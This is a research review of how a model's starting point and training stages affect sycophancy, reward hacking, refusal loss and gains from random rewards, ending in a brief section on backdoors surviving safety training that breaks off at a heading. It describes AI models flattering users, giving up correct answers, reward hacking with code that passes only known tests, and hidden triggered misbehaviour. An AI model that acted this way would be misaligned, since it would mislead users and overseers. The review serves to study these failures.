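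The researchers first fine-tuned each model to misbehave, then applied consistency training and measured the change. For sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), they used examples of tricks such as writing code that passes only the known tests.

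They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over the five methods with five seeds each. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base model and changed by −0.2 in the instruct model. Reward hacking fell by 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruct model. Testing only the instruct model, or measuring only reward hacking, would have missed the starting model's effect on sycophancy.

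Africa and Mani attribute the difference in sycophancy to RLHF, which they describe as strongly protective. The comparison doesn't isolate RLHF, because the two versions differ by everything Meta did between them. They mention in their introduction that Llama's post-training included iterative rejection sampling, which is RLHF only in the broad sense. A supervised stage could have provided the protection instead. A better test would apply consistency training to checkpoints from before and after preference training, which are public for Olmo 3. A ceiling effect could also explain the pattern, since an instruct model that already confirmed nearly every wrong answer could hardly become more sycophantic.

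The rest of the data also gives little support to a general claim about RLHF. Averaged over all five models of up to 20 billion parameters, sycophancy rose by 4.2 points, and base Llama alone accounts for about 4.0 of that. The three models other than the two versions of Llama must therefore have averaged a rise of only about half a point. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, are base models, so they should have been vulnerable too if a lack of RLHF explained base Llama's rise. Africa and Mani warn that the protection may vary between training recipes. Some of their other figures also need care, because one appendix table gives a baseline reward-hacking rate of 22.78% beside a reduction of 39.0%, and these can't both be in percentage points.

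The most useful control was greedy self-training, in which the model trains on its single most likely response to each prompt, with no selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average, a larger reduction than three of the five consistency methods achieved. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on consistency. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points under this control but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five consistency methods, so selection or revision may increase it. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one method differed significantly from the control and most of the methods also sampled responses more randomly.

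Model size may also matter. In the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, all ten runs increased reward hacking, by an average of 23 points. The researchers used only one seed per method and model at that size, so the result is more a reason to test large models separately than a reliable estimate.

### Models with equal scores that respond differently

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether models that score almost the same can still respond differently to further training. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one source, such as ordinary web text, mathematical text or "safety text", which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft responses and critiques of those responses. All six then went through identical SFT, which taught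 them to refuse harmful requests, and identical DPO on UltraFeedback.

After SFT, the web and safety models were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. DPO then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web model and 24.0 in the safety model. This 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. The seeds covered only SFT, DPO and evaluation, so the standard deviation doesn't include chance variation from the final stretch of pretraining.

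Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Lu and colleagues trained both models with GRPO to find greatest common divisors, and each then solved about 59% of the problems. The web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety model's by 6.1, although the reward did not depend on refusals.

The researchers also tested whether data order mattered by training two more models on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, DPO reduced refusals by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. A description of training could easily omit this order, but it made more difference on AdvBench than the choice between web and safety text did (11.7 points against 8.4).

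Even with the same number of training tokens, the data differed in repetition. The model went through the safety corpus, which had only 219 million distinct tokens, 2.3 times, whereas there was enough web text to avoid repetition. The difference in refusals remained when the researchers used a single pass through the safety text.

The effect depends on the size of the final stretch relative to earlier pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of the earlier total, 3.0 at about 0.1%, and 0.5 when they followed some 4 trillion tokens. The middle estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5, so the true effect there could easily be zero. The finding could still matter for full-sized models, because Olmo 3's midtraining, at 100 billion tokens, is about 1.7% of its pretraining. But only a small part of a normal midtraining mix is likely to be safety text, and this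 experiment doesn't show whether safety text would work when mixed with mostly other text.

The safety model kept more refusals, but this doesn't show that it was safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. The result is best read as a warning about choosing starting models by their scores.

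### Random rewards and the Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports the best-known case of an effect that depends on the starting model. The study replaced the correct-answer reward in RLVR with a coin toss that scored each response 1 or 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still improved by 21.4 points. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer improved it by 24.1.

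Shao and colleagues then tested each of five kinds of reward on ten models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Two methods recently published by other researchers, both using very little labelled data, also worked on Qwen models but often failed on the rest. A team that tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have credited it with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

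The researchers traced part of the gain to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it could not run the code, and it was much more accurate when it wrote code. Training with random rewards eventually raised that share to over 90%, whereas training with correct rewards raised it only temporarily. The researchers tested this explanation by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points without further training. The same words lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, and even of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

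That result suggests the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that using the chat template substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training was a return to the score it had already achieved without the template.

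Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen never did this on a newer benchmark. When they then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers.

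The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues instead emphasises clipping. Clipping typically limits the relative change to 20%, so one update can raise a probability of 0.5 by up to 0.1, but a probability of 0.05 by only 0.01. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In the original experiments, the gain disappeared when the researchers turned clipping off.

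*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated that ablation and got the opposite result. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it and sometimes fell with it. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues also found that accuracy in runs without clipping rose or fell depending on the seed, so a single run on each side can't settle the question.

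Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit because more of their responses are right, so random rewards do less damage. They reject contamination as the explanation because a distilled Llama model also improved, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve to the same degree. The smaller model's result is decent evidence that contamination isn't enough by itself, but the Llama result is poor evidence that models can improve without it, because Chen and colleagues report contamination in both that model's base and its teacher.

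In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the model that learns from them. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, running each combination 16 times. The scores are percentages of synthetic arithmetic problems solved.

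| Responses from | Model trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretrained | Midtrained | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Midtrained | Pretrained | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Midtrained | Midtrained | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The midtrained model gained more from both sets, though both models saw the same responses and rewards, so the proportion of correct responses can't be the whole explanation. However, the best scores exaggerate the gains. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average, and the other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. The last row is stronger evidence, because its average would still be 11.7 without the best run.

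Since the problems were synthetic, memorised test questions can't easily explain these gains. The results also show that an OLMo model can benefit from random rewards in some conditions. Mao and colleagues found that two other OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5% but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, much as the models with equal refusal rates lost different amounts under DPO. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The gains probably have more than one cause, and the mix may differ between Qwen and OLMo.

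### An order of work for a small budget

A team that can afford only about 20 short training runs should begin with the comparisons that could make the others unnecessary.

1. Test the starting model again with several prompts, with and without its chat template. This takes no training, and it could have accounted for most of Qwen's 21-point gain from random rewards.

2. Compare any released checkpoints stage by stage. If the behaviour appeared during SFT, there is little reason to spend the budget on preference algorithms.

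3. Run the full procedure and one plain control, with three seeds each. The control should leave out the part under suspicion but keep the amount of data and training the same, as greedy self-training roughly did for consistency training. Report every run, because an average or a best score can depend on one of them. If the seeds vary more than the two procedures differ, spend the remaining runs on more seeds.

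4. Repeat both on a starting model from another family, for six more runs. This should come before any detailed ablation, because an effect that disappears in the second model needs an explanation based on the first model's history.

5. Choose a second part that might matter and complete a two-by-two design on the first model. The full procedure and the control already supply two of the four combinations, so this takes another six runs and brings the total to 18. With three seeds it will detect only a large interaction, but it can catch a case like the invented one, in which neither part works alone.

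## Does preference training make models sycophantic?

Researchers can test whether RLHF makes models sycophantic by comparing an open model's checkpoints from before and after preference training. Several groups did this in 2026 and got different answers. Preference training made some models more sycophantic and others less, depending largely on where the preference data came from and which kind of sycophancy the researchers measured.

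### Origins of the claim

Ethan Perez and colleagues published an early measurement of sycophancy in 2022. In their prompts, a user gives a short biography, states some beliefs and asks which side of a disputed question the model supports. The models tended to pick the user's side. However, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that, in the 2022 results, large pretrained models already did this and RLHF neither increased the tendency nor removed it.

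The claim comes more from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all five sycophantic in several ways. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. These tests showed that sycophancy was common but couldn't show its cause, because all five assistants had learned from human feedback and there was no model trained without it to compare them with.

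To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which response the crowd workers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

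Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that reward model on both human and AI judgements. The researchers sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one. The responses selected this way were less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poets and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers thought that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. They concluded that human preferences were likely responsible "in part".

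In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite an account in which OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is good evidence that badly weighted feedback can make a model flatter people. It is weaker evidence about preference training in general, because the version that OpenAI restored had presumably gone through it too.

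Later writers have stated the claim more strongly than the 2023 evidence supported. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* credits Sharma and colleagues with showing that sycophancy is "a general property of RLHF-trained models". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparisons between responses cannot fully separate better answers from more agreeable ones.

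### When optimisation increases agreement

The title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that amplification is the normal result, but the theorems state a condition. Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Suppose the starting model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. The optimum of the RLHF objective weights each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Let M₁ be the average of that factor over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M₀ its average over the correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

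p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

This is higher than p only if M₁ is greater than M₀. If responses that correct the user earn higher rewards, the same optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

Suppose β = 1, all agreeing responses share one reward, all correcting responses share another, and the two rewards differ by 1.

| Agreement before training | Response with the higher reward | Agreement after training |
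| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Agreeing | 54% |
| 30% | Correcting | 14% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 2.7% |

The last row shows why a model with high confidence in a fact is partly protected against sycophancy. It rarely agrees with the false claim before preference training, so there is little agreement for training to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Keeping the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

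The overall effect therefore depends on the size of the reward differences as well as the number of prompts on each side. If 35% of prompts followed the first row of the table and 65% followed the second, average agreement would fall from 30% to about 28%, even though it rose sharply in the first group. In the experiment, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart. This is one of the few direct comparisons that use reinforcement learning against a reward model, and it supports the usual claim for that model.

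According to the theory, whether the reward favours agreement on average also depends on the average log-odds with which judges prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, so a majority preference for agreement isn't enough. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is outrageous. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so a reward model that fits these choices would slightly favour correction on average.

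Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement will be rated most favorably when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt.

### What human judges prefer

If human preferences cause sycophancy, the judges' choices should favour agreement even where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An AI grader gave each user's claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored how much each response agreed with the claim. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time in two validation tests. The table gives the percentage of response pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

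| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Part of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because it comes from agreement with valid claims. On invalid moral claims, the Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Two developers could therefore both train on human judgements and produce models that respond to such claims in opposite ways. The Arena result fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models generated the responses.

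The 2023 analysis used HH-RLHF, which has the largest overall lean of the three datasets. The same analysis of Community Alignment would have produced much weaker evidence for the claim.

AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the value. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

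Some of the sycophancy that users encounter comes from a model's context rather than its training. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training. Anyone comparing two models' sycophancy should therefore give both the same context.

### The preference stage in three open models

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at the main training stages of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three benchmarks:

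- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after a user objects.
- The Perez test, taken from the 2022 work, counts how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions.
- ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy, such as comforting people whose conduct most readers thought wrong.

Subtracting each model's score after SFT from its score after preference training gives nine changes, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more sycophancy.

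| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 | −2.6 |
| Perez | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 | +3.1 |
| ELEPHANT | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Average | −2.6 | +3.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

The nine changes average close to zero, but their standard deviation is about 4.4 points. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on every benchmark, while SmolLM3 became less so on two and stayed the same on the third. Preference training made Tülu 3 firmer about facts but more willing to echo opinions, so its average change is almost zero. A developer who read only that average would conclude that DPO had hardly affected the model.

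The nine results are also not independent, because they come from three models, with three results each, and each model went through preference training only once. Treating all nine as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about −3 to +4 points. Treating each model's average as one result widens the interval to about −7 to +7, so the data are compatible with a sizeable average effect in either direction.

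Most of the large changes came before preference training. Between the base model and the end of SFT, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points and agreement with opinions rose by 8 to 20. The SycEval rate fell by 8 to 18 points, though SmolLM3's rate dropped to 24.5% after midtraining and then climbed to 53.4% during SFT. Comparisons with base models are less reliable than comparisons between later checkpoints, because base models gave more garbled answers, which the researchers tried to filter out.

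Yang and colleagues report that the SFT models scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. That percentage makes the preference stage look less important than it sometimes was. On the Perez test, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but DPO produced 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, or 36%.

The largest increase after SFT came during RLVR, not preference training, when Olmo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points. In the recipe for Olmo 3's reasoning models, a language model grades responses to about a fifth of the RLVR prompts. If the model tested here was trained similarly, the kinds of responses the grader scores highly could explain the increase, but nobody has tested this.

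The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many training examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets. The researchers therefore argue that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

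The argument from volume has a weakness, because in preference training a model learns from the difference between two responses. A dataset with a low average score could still push a model towards sycophancy if the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones, and in all three families they did. Much of the SFT data also came from other models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences could have influenced the three families indirectly.

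At this stage, the developers trained Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with DPO, and SmolLM3 with APO, a related method. None of them used PPO, so the nine changes are evidence about RLHF only in the broad sense of the term.

### How the preference pairs were made

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with the same preference algorithm, yet their SycEval scores moved in opposite directions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the likely reason was how each team made its preference pairs.

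Their test starts with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. The user objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for an immediate correction, without naming another answer. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. From SFT to DPO, it rose from 12.5% to 31.6% for Olmo 3 but fell from 11.4% to 7.0% for Tülu 3.

The Instruct version of Olmo 3 learned from about 260,000 pairs of responses, and the Allen Institute for AI made nearly all of them in two ways. For one half, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. This method is called delta learning because Olmo is meant to learn from the difference in quality between the two Qwen models. For the other half, GPT-4.1 picked a better and a worse response from a pool of 23 open models. All of Tülu 3's pairs came from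 a process similar to this second one, with a GPT judge.

Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on each half separately. Delta learning alone raised the rate to 38.1%, and the judged pairs alone raised it to 21.1%. They then used the two Qwen models to rewrite the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, kept the prompts, and trained Tülu 3's SFT model on the result. Its rate rose to 27.0%, compared with 7.0% for the released DPO model. This run used Olmo 3's training settings, so the responses may not be the only difference, but training raised the rate instead of lowering it.

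Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the same prompts and responses produced an even larger contrast. With the usual delta-learning labels, which mark Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the student gave way in 35% of cases according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its full results. With the labels swapped, it gave way in 0.6% of cases.

Reversing the labels is useful as an experiment but would be a poor remedy for sycophancy. The resulting model answered 39.3% of the full set of questions correctly, compared with 57.7% under the usual labels, partly because it often ran out of space before choosing an answer. It also still gave way 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

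To find out what students were learning, the researchers trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The best predictor of a student's sycophancy was the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate to the rejected teacher's, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). The table shows five of the pairs. Every student started with a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

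| Chosen teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | Log ratio | Student's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

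The chosen teacher's sycophancy rate poorly predicts the student's. Qwen3-14B was rarely sycophantic, yet its student was sycophantic 36.5% of the time, because the rejected teacher was sycophantic even less often than Qwen3-14B. OLMo 2 32B was about five times as sycophantic as Qwen3-14B, but its student became slightly less sycophantic than it was at the start.

Size is a possible confounder, since the larger Qwen and Llama models were mostly the more sycophantic ones. In the OLMo 2 family, however, the smaller model is more sycophantic. When its responses were the chosen ones, the student's sycophancy rate rose to 17.9%, which suggests that the teachers' sycophancy matters apart from their size. But this is only one family, and the 15 students share nine teachers, so the correlation rests on fewer than 15 independent cases.

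Six other preference objectives (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two forms of APO) had the same effect as DPO on the Olmo 3 data, and the models trained with them gave way between 32% and 45% of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. It is therefore reasonable to pool these seven objectives when describing what this dataset does to a model, but not to pool delta learning with judged pairs, because the two moved sycophancy in opposite directions in Tülu 3. The objective's name alone also doesn't predict the direction, since APO accompanied a fall in SycEval scores in SmolLM3.

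A developer reading through Olmo 3's preference data would probably not have noticed the problem. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method rated most suspicious didn't help.

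This is hard to reconcile with the theory that models learn to agree because judges reward agreement, since the labels in this dataset mostly favoured correcting false premises. The formula for optimised agreement can still hold, because training might produce an implicit reward that favours giving way in situations the data never cover. But a bias among judges doesn't explain why the reward would favour giving way.

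### Several behaviours called sycophancy

The studies above count several behaviours as sycophancy, and these don't all appear at the same stage.

| Behaviour | Example | When it appears or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferring to a claim in the prompt | A user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, and the model picks B | Already present in base models |
| Giving way under pushback | A model drops a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure | Often appears by SFT, and DPO can raise or lower it |
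| Echoing opinions | A model takes the side that suits the user's biography | Partly present in base models, then rises during SFT and sometimes later |
| Tailored feedback | A model praises a poem more when the user says they like it | Rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning |
| Offering validation | A model comforts a user whom most readers thought in the wrong | Rises sharply during SFT in three open models |
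| Accepting a premise | A model answers a loaded question without challenging it | Already common in base models |

The best evidence for separating the first two comes from Yao and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines, each of which runs from a base model to a released assistant. They gave every checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion that one of the options was right. The suggestion might come from the user, a professor or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

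They measured how far each suggestion shifted the model's probabilities, as well as counting changed answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30. The log-odds between them are ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the wrong answer would change the model's answer. If another model's probabilities were 0.95 and 0.03, the log-odds would be about 3.5, and the same shift would not change its answer. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, even though the user influenced it just as much.

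Post-training made this lead two to twenty times as large. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore just be firmer, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

Base models already ranked the sources of a claim in much the same order as the released models trained from them. Across ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, base models and their descendants agreed on the order in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly changed how much each source counted.

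The result was different when the user pushed back with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that gave usable answers mostly kept them. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers held equally firmly. In the Tülu 3 line, the SFT checkpoint did this most often, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose during SFT, DPO and the final stage.

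The timing of a wrong suggestion affected how often released models followed it, even when the wording stayed the same. When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer, compared with 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their own correct answer. Researchers who tested only suggestions that came with the question could trace sycophancy to pretraining, while those who tested only replies could trace it to post-training.

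### Similar averages, different questions

A model's average rate can also hide which questions it gives in to the user on. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They used 240 short moral accounts and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark. The neutral remark was necessary because models sometimes change their verdict without pressure.

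In most model lines the behaviour appeared before post-training, but at different points. In Olmo 3 7B it rose steeply when midtraining introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed it at the first checkpoint the researchers could measure, but Apertus 8B showed little of it until SFT. Between the base model and the released one, the rate of giving way changed by a median of 11 percentage points, up or down.

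The particular questions on which a model gives way took shape later. Huang and Cai tested this by predicting how the released Tülu 3 8B would respond to pressure on each question. They started with a second model's answers without pressure, then added its responses under pressure. Adding those responses removed 85% of the remaining error when the second model was Tülu 3's own earlier checkpoint, saved after DPO, but only 19% when it was a model that another developer had trained from the same Llama base.

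In one account, the narrator says they baked peanut cookies for a friend because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the assistant's verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Hermes 3, the probability rose from 49% to 60%.

The near-zero average in the nine-way comparison doesn't rule out an effect, because preference training can apparently change which questions a model gives way on even when it hardly changes how often the model gives way. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints from after SFT explained 39% to 89% of the remaining variation in which questions affected the released model. Checkpoints from after DPO explained 78% to 97% across the recipes studied.

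For someone checking a model before release, an earlier checkpoint of the same model is much more useful than a closely related model. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the researchers listed the 20% of questions most affected by pressure. A list from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% for questions picked at random.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

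Yang and colleagues, Blank and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues each found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. They used different questions and objections, so the finding doesn't depend on one test, but it covers only one training run.

The two studies that tested Olmo 3's DPO stage for giving way under pushback both found an increase, of 3.3 points on SycEval and 19.1 points in the test by Blank and colleagues. The strength of the pushback may explain the difference. SycEval's objections escalate to arguments and citations, and 60.5% of the SFT model's responses already counted as sycophantic. The large increase that Blank and colleagues found disappeared when they had the user name a wrong answer. The SFT model then gave way 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, rates too high to show whether DPO made the model more sycophantic.

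Another apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Huang and Cai report that Olmo 3's Instruct route made the model give way less, while DPO clearly made it give way more. The first result compares the released model with the base model, and the second compares two later checkpoints. Olmo 3's SycEval scores show both patterns. They fell from 78.4% in the base model to 60.5% after SFT, then rose to 63.8% after DPO and 67.9% in the released model.

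It is still unclear how readily base models give way to objections. They mostly kept their answers in the experiments of Yao and colleagues, but had high rates of sycophancy on SycEval and often gave way in the moral test. Differences in the objections probably explain part of this, since a user who gives reasons or states an opinion offers more to follow than one who only expresses doubt. It may also matter that the moral test asked models to defend verdicts they hadn't chosen. Neither explanation accounts for another study, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which small base models gave way to a bare challenge about half the time.

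### A claim the evidence supports

"RLHF makes models sycophantic" is false if it means that every version of RLHF increases every sycophantic behaviour, since DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers. That result doesn't directly refute *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, because the paper's argument is about human annotators and a GPT model judged Tülu 3's pairs. But human comparisons don't always reward agreement either, which is a problem for the argument. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred responses that did not go along with invalid moral claims.

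"Don't blame the preferences" is also too general. In Olmo 3, preference training more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in to a simple objection, and reversing the labels almost eliminated the behaviour. The preference data clearly caused that increase, although no person had expressed those preferences.

It would be more accurate to say that DPO and similar methods make a model more likely to abandon correct answers under pushback when the model that wrote the chosen responses does this far more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. In the evidence for this, the models trained had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Before generating any preference pairs, a developer can measure the sycophancy of the two models that will write the responses.

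For RLHF in the strict sense, the evidence indicates that reinforcement learning increases agreement with false claims when the reward model favours agreement on those prompts, and that public reward models often do. We need a more direct test of whether human judgements cause that bias. A team could fit one reward model to Chatbot Arena votes and another to Community Alignment, then run PPO against each from the same SFT checkpoint with the same settings. If the model trained against the Arena reward model agreed with false moral claims more often, the difference would come from the preference data, though the team would still have to separate the effect of the judges' choices from that of the prompts and responses they saw.

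## Does safety training fail to remove hidden behaviour?

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained language models to misbehave when given a cue, and that safety training had not stopped the misbehaviour. Other writers now often state this result as a general fact. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) asserts that current safety mechanisms "fail to eliminate backdoors embedded during model training". A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), comes close to the opposite view, describing three groups of attacks whose backdoors a simple round of safety retraining can eliminate, though it mentions exceptions.

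Both are pooled claims, and some experiments fit each. The experiments differ in what the safety training consisted of, how the backdoor got into the model, and what the researchers counted as removing it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

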